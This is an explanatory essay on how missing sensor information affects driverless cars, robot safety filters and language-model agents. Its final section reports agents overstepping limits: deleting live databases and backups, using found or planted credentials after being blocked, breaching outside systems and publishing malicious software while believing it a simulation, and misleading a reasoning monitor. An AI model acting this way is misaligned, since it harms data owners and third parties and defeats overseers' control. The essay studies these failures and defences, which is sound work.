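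IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries, while IIHS found a 35% reduction. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy areas where people crash more often. The adjustment is reasonable, but the gap between the figures shows how much the result depends on which crashes are counted and which human drivers are used for comparison.

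Tesla reports that its cars drove 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision with supervised FSD engaged, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Tesla defines a major collision by airbag deployment and puts the US average at about 699,000 miles. But the average American car is older than a Tesla and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Teslas that people drove manually with such safety features active went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. Compared with those cars, FSD's advantage falls from about seven times to between 2.4 and 2.7 times.

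Comparing Tesla's crash figures with Waymo's reveals little about cameras, because the two companies' cars differ in too many other ways. The result also depends on which Waymo figure is used. Waymo reports 0.29 crashes per million miles, or one every 3.4 million miles, in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and by that measure Tesla looks safer. If the count includes only crashes in which the Waymo car's own airbag deployed, the rate falls to 0.05 per million miles, or one every 20 million miles, and Waymo looks three or four times safer than Tesla.

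Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while Tesla owners use FSD on both. Tesla drivers also choose when to turn FSD on, and they can take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla's figures therefore measure the software and the supervising driver together. Waymo's cars drive without a supervisor, but they operate only in areas the company has selected and can get guidance from remote staff. The two companies also wrote different software and trained it on different data. Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied.

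Comparing Tesla's unsupervised cars with Waymo's would remove one of these differences, but Electrek reported that Tesla's had driven only about 380,000 miles by July 2026. Over that distance, we would expect 1.5 police-reportable crashes at the human rate and 0.5 at Waymo's, so a count of zero, one or two would fit either rate.

Overall crash rates are also a poor way to detect failures in rare conditions. Suppose 2% of driving takes place in glare, fog or dust, and that relying on cameras alone makes crashes five times as likely in those conditions. The overall crash rate would rise by only 8%. Better software for ordinary junctions could easily offset that increase, so a camera-only car could have an excellent overall record and still be dangerous in fog.

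### A fair test of the sensors

A clean comparison would change only the sensors. Engineers could fit the same model of car with cameras, radar and lidar, then train one version of the driving software on all three and another on the cameras alone. Each version needs its own training because switching off the radar in software that had learned to use it would exaggerate how much a camera-only car needs radar.

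Both versions could then process the same recordings of glare, fog and dust. The engineers would measure how far away each version detects a vehicle ahead, how often it would brake unnecessarily, and how early it detects poor visibility. This would give an answer sooner than waiting for crashes, which are rare in these conditions. Recordings cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, so the engineers would also need to drive both versions towards dummy vehicles on a test track.

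Tesla is well placed to make part of this comparison, because it built cars with radar and later turned the radar off. NHTSA has asked for any reduced-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 change, and for the detection range of each sensor in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It has also asked for all the supporting material for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", including test records. The title alone proves little, but NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. If those records compare the same cars with and without radar, they would be better evidence about the sensors than either company's crash statistics.

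## Robot experiments that remove and restore a sensor

Researchers can give a laboratory robot a sensor, take it away and repeat the same task, which would be difficult with cars on public roads. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, using a robot arm that heated wax and poured rice. The wax task has an estimation gap because a colour camera does not measure temperature, even when the wax is already too hot. The pouring task has a prediction gap because the camera shows a spill once it has happened but cannot show beforehand whether an opaque bottle holds any rice.

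### Wax on a hotplate

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax's average temperature passed 77°C. The arm had a colour camera and a heat camera on its wrist. The colour camera could show that some of the wax had melted, but only the heat camera measured temperature.

Operators steered the arm through 180 recorded runs, in which it moved only up and down. Kim and colleagues used the heat images to label each moment safe or unsafe. They trained a world model on 140 of the runs. This is a neural network that compresses camera images into a summary and predicts how the summary will change after a given movement. A classifier gives each summary a safety score, which is negative if the wax is too hot.

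A safety filter uses these predictions to check the arm's plans. It assigns each situation a value V, which in simplified form is

V(z) = min( s(z), max over moves a of V(z after a) )

where z is the summary and s(z) is its safety score. V is the lowest score the arm will pass through from now on if it always makes the best move. When the planned move would bring V below a small threshold, the filter overrides the plan and makes the best move instead. It therefore has to learn both when to step in and what to do.

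In the test, the arm's plan was to keep the pan on the hotplate. The arm lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials when the filter used only colour images, a failure rate of 85%, and in all 20 trials when the filter used both colour and heat images. With only 20 trials, the true lift rate with heat images could be as low as about 80%, but the difference between the two results is far too large to be chance.

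A trial ended when the arm lifted the pan safely or when the filter's own classifier judged the wax unsafe. The 85% therefore reflects failures to lift the pan, not measured temperatures above the limit. Kim and colleagues also saved several versions of each filter during training and reported the best one, which probably makes all the results look somewhat better than they should.

### Avoiding the sight of failure

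The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax reached the limit, but usually chose the wrong action. Its world model correctly predicted how the picture would change as the pan rose, but wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would make the wax unsafe, so the filter learned to leave the pan where it was. One possible reason is that the operators lifted hot pans more often than cool ones, so lifting and overheating occurred together in the recordings.

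Kim and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation where they controlled exactly what each camera showed. A small vehicle heats up inside a circular hot region, cools down outside it and burns if it gets too hot. In the heat images, the vehicle becomes brighter as it warms. In the colour images, a burn appears only after the vehicle has left the hot region, and stays visible from then on.

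The vehicle started inside the region, cool and stationary. With heat images, the filter accelerated the vehicle out before it burned. With colour images alone, the filter kept the vehicle inside until it burned, because a picture of a burnt vehicle could appear only if the vehicle left the region.

The same kind of filter can work when the images do show the hazard. The wax experiment builds on a method that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) designed for failures a camera can see, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag.

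### How much an image reveals

Kim and colleagues wanted to detect an inadequate camera before a robot failed with it. They measured how much an image reduces uncertainty about whether the situation is safe:

share revealed = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X is the image. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information, which can be at most H(Y). Dividing it by H(Y) gives a value from 0, when the image provides no information about the label, to 1, when the image fully determines the label.

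This measure can show a weakness that accuracy does not. Suppose ten moments in every 100 are unsafe. A detector that always reports "safe" is right 90% of the time but reveals nothing. A second detector that flags all ten unsafe moments and ten of the safe ones is also right 90% of the time, but whenever it reports "safe", the wax is safe. It reduces the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0.20, so the share revealed is 0.57.

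| Images of the wax | Accuracy | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 87.0% | 0.221 |
| Heat | 96.9% | 0.801 |
| Colour and heat | 97.9% | 0.853 |

Accuracy with the colour images was 87%, compared with 96.9%. A detector that always reported "safe" would have done about as well as the colour images, because about 90% of the moments in the held-out recordings were safe.

A single image leaves out anything the robot could remember, so Kim and colleagues also gave each model five recent steps and had it predict the next 16 steps, or about five seconds. The colour-only model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure called F1, and the model with heat images scored 0.99. These scores mostly reflect correct "safe" predictions, which are easy to make because most moments are safe. When the colour-only model predicted that the wax would be unsafe, it was right only 36% of the time, compared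 with 95% for the model with heat images.

The mutual information figures are probably too low. The safety labels came from the heat images, so those images should contain almost all the information about the labels, yet their share was 0.801. The researchers calculated these figures by training a simple classifier on each network's summary of the image and measuring how well its probabilities matched the labels. A better classifier might extract more information from either camera, so a low score can result from a weak classifier rather than a poor sensor. The final wax scores are also based on only four recorded runs.

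Mutual information is also an average, so a sensor can have a high value and still provide no information about one rare hazard. For example, the press sensor misses every hand that enters from the side.

A designer needs reliable labels to use the test, and may have to borrow the sensor in question to get them. For example, a few days of recording with a heat camera could show whether every unit of a cooking robot needs one. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows which hidden fact matters. Kim and colleagues chose tasks in which they could control what each camera revealed, and they acknowledge that gaps are harder to identify in more complex settings.

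### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

A manufacturer might be able to afford heat cameras in the laboratory but not in every robot. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third filter that received only colour images but also had to reconstruct the matching heat images. Once trained, it needed only the colour camera.

| Sensors in training | Sensors in use | Pan lifted | When the filter stepped in |
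|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 | At widely varying temperatures |
| Colour and heat | Colour and heat | 20 of 20 | Just before the limit |
| Colour and heat | Colour | 20 of 20 | Earlier, and at more variable temperatures |

The third filter had learned how to respond to overheating wax but not when to do so. Lifting the pan off a hotplate always keeps the wax from overheating, so a network can learn this in training and rely on it later. The wax's temperature varies from one occasion to the next, so the network has to get it from an input. The extra training did not make a single colour image more informative, as the share revealed was 0.15, lower than the original 0.221.

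Training with heat images improved the model's estimates from several images in a row. The colour-only model wrongly classified 13.1% of all moments as unsafe. The training reduced this to 7.7%, but using a heat camera during operation reduced it to 0.1%.

Lifting the pan too early does no harm here, so the third filter could cope with its poor estimates by acting cautiously. A robot that had to melt the wax completely, or cook meat to a safe temperature, could not do this, because it would fail at its task if it stopped too early.

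Robots and driverless cars often learn from information they will not have when in use. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a common method in which engineers train an expert with extra information, such as the exact state of a simulator or data from expensive sensors. They then train a second system to copy the expert using ordinary inputs. This method can teach skills that are hard to learn otherwise, and some simulated robots failed to learn to walk without it.

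A system that learns by copying an expert can also fail if it lacks a sensor the expert uses. Suppose an expert with a heat camera holds the pan still at 74°C and lifts it at 76°C. If the colour images look the same at both temperatures, a system that has only those images sees two different actions for the same image. It may learn to lift the pan half the time, although lifting it every time would be safer.

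### When the camera already has the answer

Training with a sensor that is later removed can help more when the remaining sensors provide much of the same information. *PredTac* (Fan and Guo, 2026) trained a network to predict the readings of touch sensors on a robot's fingers from camera images and the arm's position. A controller then used the predictions in place of real touch readings. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 30 trials of each task.

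| Task | Camera, no touch | Camera and predicted touch | Camera and measured touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 3% | 70% | 77% |
| Pulling out a barbed part | 23% | 50% | 53% |
| Turning a valve | 37% | 90% | 87% |
| Average | 21% | 70% | 72% |

The predictor had no touch input during these trials, so the images and arm positions must have held much of the information about contact. The controller without touch data also received images and arm positions but did not use them well. However, it received only the current image, while the predictor also used earlier ones, so part of the improvement may come from memory rather than from training with touch sensors.

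The controllers did use the content of the predictions. In a simulated version of the valve task, Fan and Guo scrambled the positions of the predicted pressures without changing their values, and success fell from 44.0% to 33.3%. On the real robot, the results with predicted and measured touch differed by only two trials out of 90, but this does not prove that the two are equally good.

Software can also discard something the camera shows plainly. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball in a maze with a block that appeared only in the camera images. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push caused a collision in one scene and was safe in the other. The network that planned the ball's route had learned to predict its own future summaries. It produced nearly identical summaries for the two scenes in each pair, and a filter that used those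 summaries could not distinguish the scenes in any pair.

A second network received the same inputs but was trained only on labels showing which actions were safe. Its filter gave the right answer for both scenes in 86% of the pairs. With both filters set to miss about 2% of hazards, the second rejected 16% of safe actions and the first rejected 30%. In a separate test with the route planner running, the ball reached 72% of its reachable goals with the second network, up from 39%. Both networks used the same camera, so these improvements did not require a new sensor.

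### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the pouring task, the bottle was either empty or full of rice that could spill if the bottle was tipped. A learned controller proposed about a second of movement at a time, and a world model predicted the outcome. If the predicted probability of a spill reached a threshold at any point, the filter held the arm still.

One version of the filter used only the colour camera. The other also used touch sensors, which record how an object presses into soft pads on the gripper. A full bottle weighs more than an empty one, so it can press and pull on the pads differently.

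Kim and colleagues calibrated both versions on recorded spills. For each spill, they looked up the highest probability the model had predicted for the movement that caused it. They set the threshold low enough that no more than 12% of spill-causing movements should get through. This limit is guaranteed if new trials resemble the recorded ones.

The filter's threshold for the predicted chance of a spill was 0.24 with touch. With colour alone it had to be 0.02, so the filter blocked any movement with even a 2% predicted chance.

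| Filter | Spilled from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle | Needlessly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% | 82% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% | 40% |

Calibration made the two versions equally safe, but the version without touch refused about twice as many harmless pours. Under the two-situation limit, the error rates of a system with no useful inputs add up to 1. Those of the version without touch add up to 0.96, so the colour camera provided almost no useful information for this decision.

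This calibration suits a prediction gap because the failure eventually becomes visible. A camera can record rice on the table, so engineers can count how many spills a threshold would have missed. With the wax, colour images do not reliably show when the temperature passes the limit, so engineers would need a heat camera or a thermometer, at least for the calibration.

A calibrated miss rate is also an average over all recorded hazards, so it can hide a much higher rate for one kind. In the maze experiment, the filter that could not locate the block accepted only 1.8% of all hazards, because most hazards involved walls. But it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 2.9% for the filter that could locate the block.

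### A ceiling for any controller

To show that a sensor is inadequate, an engineer needs a limit on how well any possible controller could perform with it, because better software might improve a robot that performs badly. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derived such a limit from the information the sensor gives about the state and the best average score a robot could achieve without sensing anything.

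Take a task with a single decision and a score from 0 to 1, such as choosing a path and scoring 1 for avoiding a collision. Let q be the best average score without a sensor, and let I be the mutual information between the sensor reading and the state, in bits. No controller can achieve an average score above the largest p for which

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side measures how far a success rate of p is from a success rate of q. It is 0 when p and q are equal and grows as p rises above q.

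If the controller received sensor readings from an unrelated occasion, they would contain no information about the current state, so the average score could be at most q. Real readings differ from these only in their connection to the state, and the quantity I measures the strength of that connection. Turning a reading into an action and a score cannot strengthen the connection, so I limits how far the average score can move from q.

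The same amount of information can help more in one task than in another. If the best choice without the sensor succeeds half the time, a sensor that provides 0.1 bits can raise the success rate to at most 68%. The limit is about 99% if that choice succeeds 90% of the time.

For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues start at the last decision and work backwards, applying the same limit to the total score still available at each step. They also show that other measures of statistical distance can replace the one in the formula. Each gives a valid upper limit, so an engineer can calculate several and keep the lowest.

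### Crossing the lava without looking

Majumdar and colleagues illustrate the limit with a robot on a line of five squares. Square 3 is the goal and square 5 is a lava pit. The robot starts on square 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and can move left or right. Once it reaches the goal or the lava, it stays there. If it tries to move left from square 1, it stays where it is. At each of five moments, the robot scores 1 on the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 anywhere else.

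A robot with no sensor can reach the goal from every start by moving left once and then right twice.

| Start | Squares at the five moments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.1 |

The average score is 3.425. The end of the line provides some of the information a sensor would. After one move left, a robot that started on square 1 or 2 is certain to be on square 1, and the other two are at the goal.

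Majumdar and colleagues calculate that a robot whose sensor reports a square at random can score at most 3.5. The best fixed sequence of moves scores 3.425, so this bound is only about 2% too high. With perfect sensing, the robot would go straight to the goal and average 4.1. A blind robot can therefore get 84% of that score, and a perfect sensor would add only 0.675 points.

A poor sensor can make this robot worse off if its controller relies too heavily on the readings. *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (2018) describes a robot on square 4 whose noisy readings suggest a 40% chance that it is on square 2 and a 30% chance each for squares 1 and 4. A controller that acts on the most likely position moves the robot right, into the lava. The paper's method moves it left three times and then right twice, which is safe from every starting square.

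In a second example from Majumdar and colleagues, a robot has to catch a falling ball. It needs its sensor much more because the ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so no fixed movement works well. As the sensor becomes noisier, both the ceiling and the score of an actual controller fall. How much a robot needs to sense therefore depends both on how complicated its possible situations are and on whether one plan can succeed in most of them.

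### Proving that one sensor is better

If a robot with one sensor scores above the highest possible score for a second sensor, no controller using the second sensor can match it. Majumdar and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that chooses one of ten paths past six obstacles. With a sensor that measured distance in 50 directions, a trained neural network avoided a collision about 86% of the time. The upper limit for any controller using a five-direction sensor was 79%, calculated with 95% confidence.

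The comparison cannot show that two sensors are equally good. If the network had avoided collisions only 75% of the time, it would be unclear whether the sensor with five directions could match it.

Majumdar and colleagues introduce their work with the dispute over Tesla's cameras and Waymo's wider set of sensors, but they do not settle it. To calculate a ceiling for a camera-only car, engineers would need a reliable model of how likely each camera image is in each traffic situation, because an error in that model could make the ceiling wrong.

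The calculation also requires a limited range of scores and a finite list of actions. It checks every possible sequence of actions, which means 32 sequences for two actions over five steps, but 100 billion billion for ten actions over 20 steps.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) removes the earlier method's requirements that scores be bounded and that actions come from a finite list. It also corrects a more basic weakness. The earlier method calculates the sensor's information as if nobody were steering the robot, which can greatly overstate how much the sensor reveals.

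Suppose a position sensor has a typical error of 10 centimetres. If an unsteered car could drift about 10 metres to either side, one reading could provide up to 6.6 bits of information about its position. A good controller keeps the car within about 10 centimetres of its path, so a reading can add at most half a bit to what is already known.

Pacelli and Theodorou use this connection to tighten the limit. They express performance as a cost, such as the error in following a path, and look for the lowest cost any controller could achieve. If the cost is low, the car stays close to its path. This caps the information from the sensor, which in turn limits how low the cost can be. Their method finds the one cost that equals the limit it implies.

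On a simple problem with a known answer, the new limit reached more than 80% of the true minimum cost when the sensor was very noisy. It was much weaker for a simulated car with an accurate sensor, where it was only about 10% of a conventional controller's cost. The true minimum could be anywhere between the limit and the controller's cost, so an engineer could not tell whether to improve the controller or the sensor.

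## AI agents that know their surroundings only through text

A language-model agent is a program built around a model such as Claude or GPT. The model reads text and proposes an action, such as a command or a database query. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats. Unlike a robot, which has only the sensors its makers fitted, an agent can often get missing information by opening a file, running a query or asking a person.

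### What an agent has in place of sensors

An agent's inputs are its instructions, the files it reads, the output of its tools and people's answers to its questions. Deleting an old database is safe if nobody uses it any more or a good backup exists elsewhere, but a user who asks an agent to delete it may mention neither. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine which actions the user wants. For example, "Delete the test database" is underspecified if the server has three test databases rather than one.

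The agent may be able to look up what the request leaves out. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a mock company network with one tool that lists each server as production (live) or staging (a copy for testing) and another that reports on backups. An agent there can tell a safe deletion from a disastrous one only if it uses these tools. Unlike a light curtain, which responds to a hand automatically, an agent first has to recognise that there is something to check.

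Agents can also lose an input or act on an old one. In 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she thought that summarising its conversation history had made the agent lose her instruction to wait for approval. In February 2026 a coding agent at DataTalks.Club relied on an out-of-date record of the company's servers and deleted the live database along with its automatic backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that Amazon recovered the data a day later from an internal copy.

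### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

An AI coding agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the token worked across environments and that the hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. The backups were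 on the same volume as the live data, so one command deleted both.

The agent had some warning signs. The token came from a file unrelated to its task, and deleting storage is a drastic way to fix a login problem. The agent apparently did not find out that the volume held live data or that deleting it would also delete the backups. A token that allows deleting a volume usually also allows looking up what is using the volume, so the agent could probably have learned that the data was live. To learn about the backups, it would have needed Railway's documentation or a person who knew how Railway stored them.

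When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This suggests that its input included the rules, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards.

The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later restored the data and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

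In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Its user had already declared the freeze, so the agent did not need to look anything up to know about it. Kaya and colleagues point out that instructions failed to stop the agents at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and that in each case the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

### Real systems behind a supposed simulation

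Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, four models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, also published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed.

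The models also needed to know which systems they were allowed to attack, and none of the prompts included this. But the models received a lot of accurate information from their tools, and some of it contradicted the prompt.

Anthropic measured how much of this evidence Mythos 5 had discounted by showing each tool output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest. Since the same model could recognise the outputs as real, this was mainly a failure to use information it had received.

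When its practice target shut down, the second model, an internal research model, did test whether the internet it could reach was real, but it wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica. The evidence was more mixed than in the first model's case, since some replies came back implausibly fast. Even so, a separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run. The model later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

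Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It made almost no attempt to find out whether it had permission to target the company.

The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but another configuration error stopped the exit command from working. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working exit in a replay, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

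Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with added text to see what would have stopped the models.

| Model | Added text | Replays in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
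| Mythos 5 | None | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, three turns earlier | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before | 10% |

More evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions. Adding such evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package made it acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from using that route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated alternative.

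In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that they also involved two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task. It still thinks properly isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercises.

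This judgement fits the replays well. The false statement explains how the incidents began, but not why Mythos 5 held to it despite so much contrary evidence. However, Anthropic is assessing its own models, and it has asked METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was fake, which it was. The test therefore does not show how they would act if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

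### Whether agents notice what is missing

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents respond to vague instructions. They wrote 69 server and software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. For each task they varied how clearly the prompt stated the action, the target and the possible damage, which gave 2,208 prompts. They then ran five combinations of model and harness, with no human approving the agents' actions.

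When the prompt named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", that share fell to 9%, and the agent acted on a wrong target in 75%. The agents could often see several candidates and picked a plausible one instead of asking.

The agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). They varied greatly in how often they asked a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% or 45% of runs, depending on the harness, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in its maker's own harness but in only 10.5% in another, possibly because its maker's harness made asking easier. Most of these models were small, and more capable ones might do better.

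*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests different kinds of missing information separately. It removes the goal, the context or the constraints from the instructions for 48 tasks, or makes them vague. The study covers five models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of tasks but obeyed the constraints in only 4.7% of runs.

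Much of that fall comes from the missing input, because an agent cannot knowingly follow a rule it has not received. But the agents also rarely asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions they did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%. When goals were missing, full answers to the agents' questions would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. An agent with no goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish a job without noticing that a prohibition is missing.

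### Whether they ask useful questions

An agent that asks about everything wastes people's time, so it needs to work out which answers could change its decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, put a number on this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses. A person, or a simulated person, knows facts that are missing from the records. The cost of not knowing a fact is

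cost = min over plans of max( loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true )

Here the loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The formula picks the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, that loss is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask.

In one task, a driver has to return by 10:00, but the records give 11:40. Not knowing the real deadline causes a loss of 0.353 if the agent has only the records, but 0.007 if it already knows the other hidden facts. Not knowing about an unrecorded 25-minute limit on rides causes no loss in the first case, but a loss of 0.141 in the second. The value of a question can therefore change with each answer, so an agent cannot simply rank its questions at the start.

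Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with similar ones that made no difference to the best plan. Four recent models acted as the agent and could question a simulated person whose replies imitated those of human volunteers. When the models were given all the facts, their first plans were unworkable in 5 to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, the range rose to 58 to 98%. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that did not, so their questioning was only slightly better than indiscriminate.

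The rules made asking questions harder than it often is at work. The simulated person answered only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing, whereas a helpful colleague might have listed them all. But people do not always offer what they know. When human volunteers replied to a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

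### Permissions in place of knowledge

If an agent's credentials do not allow it to delete live data, it cannot do so by mistake, even when it cannot tell which data is live. If the token in the PocketOS files had worked only in staging, the agent's mistake could not have affected the live database.

Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models routine tasks with hidden hazards on nine data systems, first with default permissions and then with restricted permissions on eight of the systems. The table shows how many of 432 trials ended with original records permanently lost, not counting a backup table stored beside them.

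| Data system | Default permissions | Restricted permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 14 | 0 |
| MySQL | 31 | 29 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 21 |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted permissions blocked those commands. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, most came from changing or deleting individual rows, which the restricted permissions allowed because ordinary work requires such changes. In one MySQL task, when the database blocked the agent from emptying or dropping a table, the agent deleted rows from it instead in 8 of 36 trials.

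Restricted permissions also failed to protect the live data when a scripted cleanup meant for staging ran on it, because the same login could delete rows in both environments. A separate login for each environment would prevent this mistake, but it requires more administration, and an agent with only the staging login cannot do legitimate work on the live system. In the experiment, the restricted permissions lowered success on ordinary tasks by at most nine percentage points where this could be measured, but they blocked changes to table structure that users had asked for.

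An agent that can search for missing facts can also find credentials that give it extra permissions. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, mostly after the database had refused a command. The model Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. Restricting permissions can therefore reliably make up for an agent's lack of knowledge only if the agent can't reach stronger credentials.

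Backups protect against mistakes that permissions allow. In 80 scripted tests on four database systems, mistakes permanently destroyed data in 68 when there was no prepared backup and in none when there was one. Conditions were ideal, because the backup was fresh and nobody had changed the data since it was made. A backup also has to be stored where the agent cannot delete it, unlike the one at PocketOS.

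### Labels, checks and assuming the environment is real

Labelling each environment takes little effort and would help an agent that reads the labels. But somebody has to keep them accurate, and a wrong label can be worse than none, as the Anthropic incidents showed. Agents can also overlook a correct label. In the Valkey trials, the agent had a note identifying the live and staging databases, but every connection started in the live one. In 23 trials, the agent emptied the live database because it had not switched to staging first. A label works better when the system repeats it just before a risky action, since Mythos 5 followed a reminder much less often after only three turns.

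A harness can also require approval before any step that is hard to undo. This slows the work, and people may stop reading the requests. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may well be harmless, but people who approve nearly every request can easily approve a harmful one out of habit. The request may also leave out information they need to judge the action. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that a person can approve an exact command without being shown which files it will delete.

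Software can do some of this checking. Anthropic found that a filter in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements about a simulation misled it. It flagged about half when it didn't see the reasoning. A monitor should therefore get its evidence about the environment from a source other than the agent's account.

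The hosting service could check each deletion request and refuse it if the data is live or has no separate backup. Railway's 48-hour delay is simpler because it makes a mistaken deletion reversible without the service having to detect the mistake. However, customers have to wait for storage to be freed or sensitive data to be erased.

Agents could also act as if every environment were real, which limits them to actions that would be acceptable whether or not it is. This would have kept Mythos 5 from publishing its package. It would not have been enough for Opus 4.7, which already regarded its target as real, so agents would also have to avoid any system they had not been clearly authorised to touch.

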